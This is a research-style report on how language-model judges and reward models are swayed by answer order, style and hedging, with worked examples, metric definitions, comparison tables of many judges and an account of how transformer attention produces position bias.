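# Biases of RLHF-trained language models as preference annotators: position, style and hedging

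## What is a preference annotation, and when is a judgment biased?

A preference annotation records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models use these annotations to train models to give the kind of answer that annotators prefer, and to rank finished models. People supplied the first annotations, but language models now supply many of them. Often these models have themselves been trained on human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their judgments depend partly on which answer comes first in the prompt, how an answer is formatted, and whether it admits doubt, none of which ought to matter. How serious this is depends on what the annotation is for and what counts as a bias.

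### One prompt, two answers, three annotators

Take the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" Answer 1 is "About 70 °C." Answer 2 is "I'm not sure, but I think about 70 °C, because the air pressure up there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level."

A human annotator reads both answers and marks the one they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to do this for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later RLHF. To save time, they had contractors rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

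A reward model takes the prompt and a single answer and returns a number, say 1.5 for Answer 1 and 0.5 for Answer 2. The two answers never appear together in its input, and the comparison is made afterwards by subtracting one score from the other.

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that contains an instruction, the question and, usually, both answers. Its output may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes a finer-grained method. The researchers ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=" and took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. They then rescaled these to add up to one, for example 0.6 and 0.4.

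An annotator can show position bias only if it sees the answers in the same prompt, but length, formatting and tone can sway it even when it sees each answer alone. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same bias tests on 11 judges that write out verdicts and 7 reward models. They left the position column blank for the reward models, because an answer scored alone has no position. This depends on the input rather than the type of model. Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate single answers from 1 to 10, and order cannot affect those ratings either.

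### From labels to a trained model

RLHF starts from a base model that can only continue text. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train this model on prompts paired with good answers until it responds to questions instead of extending them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers their contractors had written. Developers then collect pairwise labels, on 33,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' case, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, they optimise the policy, the field's word for the model being trained. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting point limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

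The fitting step rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With the rewards above, r1 − r2 is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick Answer 1. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Fitting means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over all labelled pairs. If the annotator picked Answer 1, this pair's term in the average is 0.31. If she picked Answer 2, the term is 1.31, and fitting moves r2 up and r1 down.

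*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes r in the usual way, as a latent true reward that represents human preferences. But the procedure fits r to choices, and the formula treats a choice the same whether the reason for it was good or bad. If annotators pick the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 73 times in 100, the best fit to those labels adds one point of reward for confidence.

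Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), rewrote the reward of an answer in terms of the policy itself:

r = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that sets how closely training keeps the policy to the starting model. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference and only the probabilities from the two models remain, scaled by β. If training has doubled the probability of Answer 1 and halved that of Answer 2, and β is 0.1, the implied reward difference is about 0.14 and the implied probability that Answer 1 wins is 0.53. Developers can then train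 the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The labels are the same as before, so a bias in them can reach the policy under either method.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. He describes the preference stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

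AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces human annotators with an LLM judge. Lee and colleagues had versions of Google's PaLM 2 label pairs, fitted a reward model to the resulting probabilities and trained a policy against it. In 71% of comparisons, human evaluators preferred that policy's summaries to those of a model that had only been fine-tuned. They preferred the summaries of a policy trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time, and when they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. The team estimated that the machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also point out that fitting a reward model to such labels is a form of distillation, which copies one model's behaviour into another. There is no reason to expect the copy to leave out the judge's biases.

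The PaLM 2 labellers in that experiment had gone through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, and they still showed position bias, especially the smaller ones. "AI feedback" therefore does not always mean feedback from an RLHF-trained model, and a bias in an LLM judge is not necessarily a product of RLHF.

### Bias, error and taste

Zhou and colleagues give a definition of bias that covers most of what this report needs. Let Q be the quality of the answers at the task, Z their task-irrelevant features, and C the context of the judgment, including the order of the answers and any remark about what most people think. An ideal verdict depends only on Q. A judge is biased when changes in Z or C systematically change its verdicts while Q stays fixed. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a study of LLM judges for computer code, gives a similar definition based on robustness.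 It treats bias as a systematic failure to keep verdicts the same under changes that preserve meaning.

Plain mistakes fall outside the definition. A judge that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" may just be bad at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this judgment error, and their complaint that earlier benchmarks counted such cases as bias is fair.

Random error is harder to exclude from a measure of bias, because a noisy judge also changes its verdicts when someone edits the answers. The direction of the changes helps separate the two. Across 4,504 pairs, the irrelevant features that Zhou and colleagues introduced turned 1,087 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts into wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts into correct ones, which indicates a strong bias. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 288 and 243 over 3,004 pairs, a difference just short of significance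 at the 5% level (p = 0.056), although pooling nine different features might hide effects that run in opposite directions. The team's headline measure, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong, is 11.4% for this reward model and includes a fair amount of noise. Zhao and colleagues avoid some of this problem by repeating identical judgments and reporting separately how often the verdict stays the same.

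Some judgments are a matter of taste. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while the other warmly suggests a single practice run and some rest. An annotator who picks the second reply for its warmth has not made an error. The same preference for warmth would be irrelevant in judging answers to a question about boiling points.

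What should not decide the verdict depends on the purpose of the annotation, which differs between projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about a fact or about a community's standards. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how a system behaves. In the first role, a preference for bullet points is a mistake if the designers wanted prose. In the second, it is irrelevant if the question is whether a claim is true. In the third, it counts as a vote, and disagreement among annotators is not a sign of faulty labelling.

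Human ratings do not always express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had rated near-identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The team examined 44 conflicts over identical text and classed 57% as cases where the annotator had no preference, 32% as preferences formed on the spot, 9% as confusion about the task, and a single case as a real but unsettled opinion. Because these cases were selected for their conflicting scores, the shares do not describe annotation in general. They do undercut the idea that human labels are a fixed standard for measuring a model's deviation.

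### Measured against what?

Researchers have used three yardsticks for bias in a judge, and a judge can look fine on one and bad on another.

The oldest way to evaluate a judge is to compare its choices with people's. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several studies that did this, and Lee and colleagues scored their AI labellers by how often they preferred the same response as humans. This agreement rate has a ceiling well below 100% because people also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a judge that matches a contractor in 73% of pairs is not necessarily wrong in the other 27%. *PromptOps* (2026) therefore advises comparing a judge's agreement with humans to the agreement among the humans. A more serious problem is that people and models may share a bias, which comparing them would not reveal. For example, fake references and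 rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges, according to work by Chen and colleagues cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

Correctness does not depend on anyone's taste, but it can be used only for prompts with a checkable answer, and accuracy reflects both bias and ability. Bias can even raise accuracy. Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompts of judges that compared a good and a bad piece of code. Several cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the good code and lowered it sharply when they pointed to the bad. A distracting remark reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. High accuracy on clean data is also weak evidence that a judge will resist bias. Two of Zhou and colleagues' reward models both scored about 83%, but one reversed its correct verdicts twice as often as the other when irrelevant features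 were introduced.

The remaining way to test for bias is to compare the judge with itself, by changing something irrelevant in the input and checking whether the verdict changes. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), almost all research on judge bias describes it through input changes of this kind. The simplest version is the swap test, which presents the same pair in both orders. These tests require neither human labels nor a correct answer. The reference point is what *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls the ideal judgment, meaning the verdict the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, whether right or wrong. A judge that cannot do square roots may therefore show no bias, as long as it is wrong in the same way every time.

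A hypothetical example shows how widely these measures can disagree. Suppose a judge always picks the more confident answer, and that answer is correct in 80 of 100 pairs and preferred by humans in 75. The judge is then 80% accurate and agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Yet rewriting every pair so that the confident tone moves to the other answer would flip all 100 verdicts.

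I would trust the rewriting test most for the biases at issue here, but somebody has to decide that the change was irrelevant. Swapping the order of the answers is safe, but rewriting their style is less safe because it can also change their quality. In their test of confident tone, Zhou and colleagues had one Gemini model rewrite the answers and a stronger one discard pairs whose quality ranking no longer matched the human label, which left 351 of 500 pairs. The filter was itself an LLM judge, so it may have biases of its own. Removing expressions of doubt is a problem even in principle, because "I'm not sure" is information if the answer is a guess, and deleting it can make the answer worse.

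### Three things called hedging

"Hedging" can refer to two features of answers and one feature of verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among their model's faults. The phrase could mean that the answers expressed doubt, lacked substance, or were simply long.

A weakener is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but I think" in Answer 2. A strengthener expresses certainty, as in "I am confident that". Vagueness is the use of many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. "Water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains, where pressure and other conditions all play a part" is vague because it doesn't give the temperature, though it contains no weakener. Answer 2 has a weakener but is quite specific. Judges can react differently to the two features. Zhou and colleagues test separately whether judges favor confident wording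 and whether they favor specific-looking detail. The judge model Auto-J-13B reversed 45.5% of its correct verdicts in the confidence test and 75.1% in the detail test. Kimi-K2-Instruct reversed more in the confidence test (9.0%) than in the detail test (1.4%).

A judge hedges its verdict when it declares a tie, gives a middle score or abstains. How often this happens depends first on whether the prompt allows it. Gu and colleagues describe a two-option format that forces a choice, a three-option format that adds a tie, and a four-option format that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". Failing to follow the format is different from hedging. One general-purpose Qwen configuration in Zhao and colleagues' study returned a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, and often produced free text until it reached its length limit.

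Averaging can also make a judge look hedged when it wasn't. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, Answer 1 receives 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the recorded label is 0.5. A judge that found the answers equally good both times would produce the same label.

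## How much does the order of two answers change the verdict?

Most evidence on position bias comes from the swap test, but researchers summarise its results in different ways. A judge can look unbiased on one summary even when a third of its verdicts change with the order of the answers.

### One hundred pairs, judged twice

Suppose Judge X compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and must pick a winner each time. The same answer wins both times on 62 pairs. On 30 pairs, X picks the first slot twice, so a different answer wins each time. On the remaining 8, it picks the second slot twice.

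Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, here 62%. The flip rate is the share on which the verdict changes, here 38%. Neither rate measures which slot X prefers, so researchers also count how often each slot wins across all 200 verdicts. On each of the 62 stable pairs, the winning answer stood first once and second once, so these pairs give the first slot 62 wins. The 30 pairs on which X picked the first slot twice add 60. The first slot therefore wins 122 of 200 verdicts, or 61%, and the aggregate measure |P(first wins) − 0.5| is 0.11.

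Judge Y is also consistent on 62 pairs. On 19 of the other pairs it picks the first slot both times, and on the remaining 19 it picks the second slot both times. The first slot therefore wins 100 of Y's 200 verdicts, so Y's aggregate bias is zero even though order decides as many of its verdicts as of X's.

If F is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and S the share on which the second slot does, then without ties:

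flip rate = F + S

P(first wins) − 0.5 = (F − S) / 2

The aggregate measure can therefore never exceed half the flip rate, and it can be far smaller.

Ties complicate both formulas. A judge may declare a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, which changes the verdict even though neither slot has won twice. Ties can also make an unbiased judge look biased. If a judge declares a tie in 10% of its verdicts and otherwise favours neither slot, the first slot wins 45% of all verdicts, and the aggregate measure is 0.05 unless the researchers exclude ties.

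A one-sided lean like X's distorts a judge's score most when the order of the answers is fixed. If X picks the better answer in 50 of its 62 stable pairs, it would score 80% on a benchmark that always lists the better answer first and 58% on one that always lists it second. Judge Y, with the same 50 correct stable pairs, would score 69% on both. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) encountered this problem in *Reliability without Validity*. A standard way of loading RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs with a known better answer, puts that answer first every time. A judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%, so they shuffled the order before testing.

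### Early measurements and the quality gap

Position bias was among the first faults researchers found in LLM judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of answer pairs. The other judges they tested were less consistent. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that answer order can change how models rank. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT itself on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers.

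Lee and colleagues showed their PaLM 2 labellers each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often a labeller chose the same position both times. The large model did so on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. Random choice would give 50%, so the extra-small model did slightly worse than chance.

The largest early study is *Judging the Judges* (2025), for which Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. They concluded that random variation could not explain the position effects, which differed considerably between judges and tasks. The effects depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and were larger when the gap was smaller. Prompt length had little influence.

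A simple model explains why. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, let θ stand for how much better answer A is than answer B, and β for the judge's pull towards the first slot, with negative values for a pull towards the second. The log-odds that A beats B are then:

2θ + 2β when A comes first

2θ − 2β when A comes second

Ignoring ties, a judge with position bias β = 0.5 prefers a much better answer A (θ = 2) to B 99% of the time when A comes first and 95% when it comes second. If A is only slightly better (θ = 0.1), the judge prefers it 77% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. Order changes which answer is more likely to win only when the difference in quality is smaller than the position bias.

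The two formulas also show why the swap is necessary. If A always comes first, the data determine only the sum θ + β, so the effect of a good answer can't be separated from the effect of a favoured slot. With both orders, subtracting one log-odds from the other and dividing by four gives β. Real judges return a verdict rather than log-odds, so Zhang and colleagues estimate β from many swapped pairs.

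### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They measured aggregate bias for every judge on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates and repeatability on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Repeatability, or test-retest reliability, is a judge's agreement with itself when given the same prompt again, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

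The table gives ten of the judges, in order of aggregate bias.

| Judge | Aggregate bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
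| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Aggregate bias across the 21 models ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, a recent flagship, has the fourth-highest value.

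The judges rank differently by flip rate than by aggregate bias. GPT-5.4-mini has less than a sixth of GPT-5.4's aggregate bias but changes its verdict more often. Minimax M2.7 is close to Judge Y, with an aggregate bias of 0.020 and a flip rate of 18.1%, almost as high as Qwen's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the 17 judges with a flip rate, so its aggregate bias of 0.002 could mean that it is very stable or that its errors cancel out. Norman and colleagues advise anyone deploying a judge to report the aggregate measure and to treat values above 0.10 as a warning. Minimax and GPT-4o-mini would both pass that check, although GPT-4o-mini's verdict on JudgeBench depends on the order in 38% of pairs.

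The aggregate figures are somewhat doubtful. Without ties, Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% allows an aggregate bias of at most 0.095, half of what Norman and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and several other judges also exceed their limits. MT-Bench allows ties, and Norman and colleagues don't explain how ties enter P(first wins), so some of the reported bias may only reflect how often judges declare ties. The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether Qwen favours the first or the second position. The flip rates are easier to interpret, but for some of the newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they describe an artificial condition, because the researchers switched off or restricted built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

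Across the 17 judges, the average flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate triples. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead flip even less often on JudgeBench. This fits the finding about quality gaps if the gap that matters is the one the judge can perceive. On JudgeBench, Opus 4.6 picks the correct answer 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 68%. If a judge cannot tell which of two proofs is valid, they seem about equally good to it, so position can determine the verdict. The comparison does not prove this, since a judge that favors one position will also make more mistakes.

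Percentage agreement with human preferences would not have revealed these differences. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the human choice in 84.9% of pairs and Qwen 3 8B in 81.0%, although Qwen flips five times as often. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for chance agreement: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Gemini's kappa is 0.51 and Qwen's is 0.41. The correction for chance, to which they attribute the drop, cannot fully explain it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their percentages leave out pairs that humans called ties, and the kappa values presumably include them. If so, much of the drop comes from judges and humans disagreeing about ties.

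Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a larger order effect in *PRIMEAPE*. They gave 12 judges 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and asked for verdicts on five criteria in a single prompt: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Judges could declare a tie on each criterion. The position score counts +1 when the first slot wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, so without ties it equals 2 × (P(first wins) − 0.5).

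The average score is +0.14, a modest lean towards the first answer, but only 64.8% of verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped. The judges pick whichever answer comes first in both orders in 15.0% of cases, and whichever comes second in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, they declare a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, so a test that ignored ties would miss almost half of the unstable verdicts.

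Three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, lower the average share of verdicts that survive. All three also failed to give a usable pair of verdicts in a third or more of cases. Without them, the share of surviving verdicts rises to 73% and the mean score falls to +0.07. Claude Sonnet 4 keeps 87.4% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.8%, with scores of 0.00 and +0.01. On these data at least, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairly stable judge as well as having low aggregate bias. Qwen3-32B looks just as neutral, with a score of −0.01, but it changes 31.9% of its verdicts, mostly into or out of ties.

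These numbers fit an improvement among the strongest judges since 2023, from 65% consistency for GPT-4 to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, although the prompts and tie rules may differ. Small and cheap models have improved much less, but they are attractive as annotators because large preference datasets require so many judgments.

### Repeating a judgment is not the same as swapping it

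Qwen 3 8B has the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges, 0.992, and also the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the second-highest reliability and a high aggregate bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. A judge can be both reliable and biased because the reliability test repeats each prompt with the answers in the same order, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score perfectly.

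Conversely, random variation can be mistaken for position bias in a swap test. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. The models ran at the default temperature of 1.0, at which output varies from run to run. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it measures disagreement across repeated trials, not between the two orders.

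The average covers 14 questions on which only 2.9% of verdicts departed from the majority and 15 on which 23.6% did. If a share m of verdicts departs from the majority, two independent runs disagree with a probability of about 2m(1 − m). That gives roughly 6% for the first group and 36% for the second, or about 20% overall. A judge this noisy would therefore show a flip rate of around 20% in a single swap test even if it had no position bias.

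Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the average departure from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At that setting, order accounts for most of a flip rate of 19% or 38%, but some noise remains. Noise probably explains part of Minimax M2.7's 18.1% flip rate, because its reliability of 0.888 is the lowest of the 17 models. Researchers need repeated runs in each order to separate noise from the effect of order for a given judge.

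Yagubyan also calculated that, on average, 11 runs were enough for the majority verdict to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability, but for the unsteady questions even 50 runs were not enough. More runs in the same order make it clearer which verdict the judge tends to give in that order, but they cannot remove position bias.

### The favoured slot depends on the task

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, answer A, on 21 of 29 questions, a result that chance would produce about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could easily produce. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A and the larger GPT-4o had written every answer B, so GPT-4o-mini may prefer its own answers rather than the first position, as the paper acknowledges.

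The result is also hard to interpret because the paper describes A as the answer that comes first but says the order was random from trial to trial. If the order was random and A refers to GPT-4o-mini's answer, a majority for A does not reflect position. If A always came first, the effects of position and authorship cannot be separated. Better evidence of a preference for the first slot comes from the swap test by Mikhailov and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini picked the first slot in both orders in 22.1% of cases and the second slot in both orders in 6.7%.

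On news summaries, the same model tends to favor the other position. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries rated by experts and crowdworkers, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders. The next table compares their counts with the results from the other two studies. The SummEval percentages are calculated on the assumption that the counts cover all 1,000 pairs.

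| Judge | Material | First slot twice | Second slot twice | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | PRIMEAPE answers | 22.1% | 6.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SummEval summaries | 2.7% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench answers | – | – | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SummEval summaries | 0.1% | 79.4% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SummEval summaries | 3.8% | 6.8% | 14.2% |

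GPT-4o-mini changes its verdict about equally often on MT-Bench and SummEval, but it prefers opposite slots on the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 prefers the same slot on both, but its bias looks mild on MT-Bench and is much stronger on SummEval, where it picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. The estimated β is −2.35 for Haiku and −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues start by assuming that θ has a standard deviation of 1, and on that scale few pairs of summaries differ by enough to overcome a bias of 2.35.

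The researchers used different denominators, but this does not explain the contrast. Zhang and colleagues' statement that 87% of Haiku's cases go to the second slot covers only the pairs on which the verdict changed. The table uses all 1,000 pairs, and the contrast remains. Different tie rules are not an obvious explanation either, since all three studies had a tie option. The MT-Bench measure does not show which slot a model favours, so Haiku may lean towards the second slot there as well. That would remove any conflict in direction, but not the gap between 12.3% and 90.8%.

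The prompts are a more plausible explanation. For SummEval, the judges saw the source article and both summaries and had to answer with a single letter (A, B, or C for a tie), without reasoning first. The judges on MT-Bench gave some written reasoning with their verdicts, so its absence on SummEval may have hurt Haiku. It does not explain the reversal in GPT-4o-mini, because the PRIMEAPE swap test did not ask for reasons either. Wording can also matter a good deal. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

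The SummEval prompt always labels the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so a judge that tends to answer "B" would produce the same counts as one that favors the summary it reads last. Swapping the summaries does not separate these two biases, because the labels stay in place. Researchers would have to swap the labels as well.

The remaining possible explanation for the lean towards the second slot is the task itself. Summaries of the same article resemble each other more than two free answers to a chat question do, and the judge has to check them against a long text. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on 303 MT-Bench comparisons with the same protocol, which could have shown whether the lean came from the summaries or the prompt. However, they reported only how well their method predicted human labels, not how often each slot won.

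The best evidence that the task affects position bias comes from a comparison within one study. Mikhailov and colleagues collected all five verdicts on each pair of answers from the same prompt, so the answers and their order were identical for every criterion. The average position score was +0.20 for relevance but +0.06 for naturalness. It also varied by language, from about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish to less than +0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French, although the English part contains different questions and older answers. A measurement of a judge's position bias therefore applies to a particular prompt and task, and using it to correct the same judge's verdicts in other settings could shift them in the wrong direction.

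There is little evidence on the newest models. The newest judge in PRIMEAPE is GPT-5, and the newest in Norman and colleagues' study were released in March 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most recent judge in any of the four 2026 studies. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively free of position bias, since its estimated β of −0.11 is statistically compatible with zero. But their counts suggest that it favors the second slot. Of the 142 pairs on which the model changed its verdict, it chose the second slot in both orders on 68 and the first slot in both orders on 38. A judge with no preference between slots would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

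## Does RLHF cause position bias?

A language model can show position bias without RLHF, as Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 labellers did. RLHF could still strengthen or reverse the bias. Whether it does depends on how order can affect a verdict and whether anything in RLHF rewards favouring one position.

### How order affects the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then updates these representations in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, with more weight on some than on others. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

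Suppose a judge's prompt contains a question, Answer 1, Answer 2 and a request for a verdict, in that order. The tokens of Answer 2 can attend to Answer 1, but not the reverse, so only the model's representation of Answer 2 can take the other answer into account. The last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its verdict, can attend to both answers. Swapping them changes the information this token receives about each, even though their wording stays the same.

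Order also matters because of position encodings, which make attention depend on distance. The most common type, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that grows with its position. As a result, attention between two tokens tends to weaken with the distance between them. Within a single layer, this favours Answer 2, which is usually closer to the verdict.

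Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only causal attention and positional encodings make a transformer sensitive to token order, because its other parts treat a token the same wherever it appears.

The causal mask also increases the first token's influence with each layer. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, a third of the last token's representation comes from the first token after one layer. The middle token's representation now also contains some of the first token's, which it passes on in the next layer, so the first token's share of the last rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with attention and a causal mask alone, and under mild conditions on the model's weights,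 this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content.

Position encodings pull the other way. Wu and colleagues analyse a simple type that subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for every token of distance. After t layers, the influence of a token x places back is, up to constant factors:

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the paths information can take through intermediate tokens, and the exponential is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at x = t / (e^m − 1). With t = 32, the most influential token is about 300 places back when m = 0.1 and about 50 places back when m = 0.5. Extra layers move the peak towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

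To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up an item's label in a sequence of eight labelled items. Although the matching item was equally likely to appear in any position during training, the networks favoured early positions, and networks with more layers did so more strongly. When the researchers instead put the match at the beginning or the end of every training sequence, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends. Position bias can therefore arise from the architecture alone, and training data can also cause it.

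Large models do not in fact depend almost entirely on their first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which add a token's old representation to the output of the attention step. If half of each new representation in the three-token example is the old one, then after three layers the last token's representation comes 45% from the first token, 25% from the middle one and 30% from itself, so the middle token contributes least.

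In real models, the carried-over part varies from layer to layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured it and predicted how strongly each position in a text should influence the next word, then compared the predictions with the measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. On average, influence would have to move by 9% of the text's length for the prediction to match the measurement, compared with 62% for a calculation without residual connections. Influence often followed a U shape, stronger at both ends of the text than in the middle. The models include Qwen3-8B-Base and other base models, so position has an uneven influence before any preference training.

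However, an answer that has more influence on the verdict may lose because of it, if the judge gives more weight to its faults. The first tokens in a judge's prompt also usually belong to the instructions. Whether Answer 1 or Answer 2 falls into the neglected middle depends on their lengths and on how much text comes before and after them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the mechanism directly. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other and replaces their places in the prompt with places based on how relevant the model's own attention makes them. This requires no retraining, and the researchers prove that the output is then the same in both orders. They also ran the judges without PINE on RewardBench, once with the correct answer always first and once with it always second:

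| Judge | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-Chat 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% |
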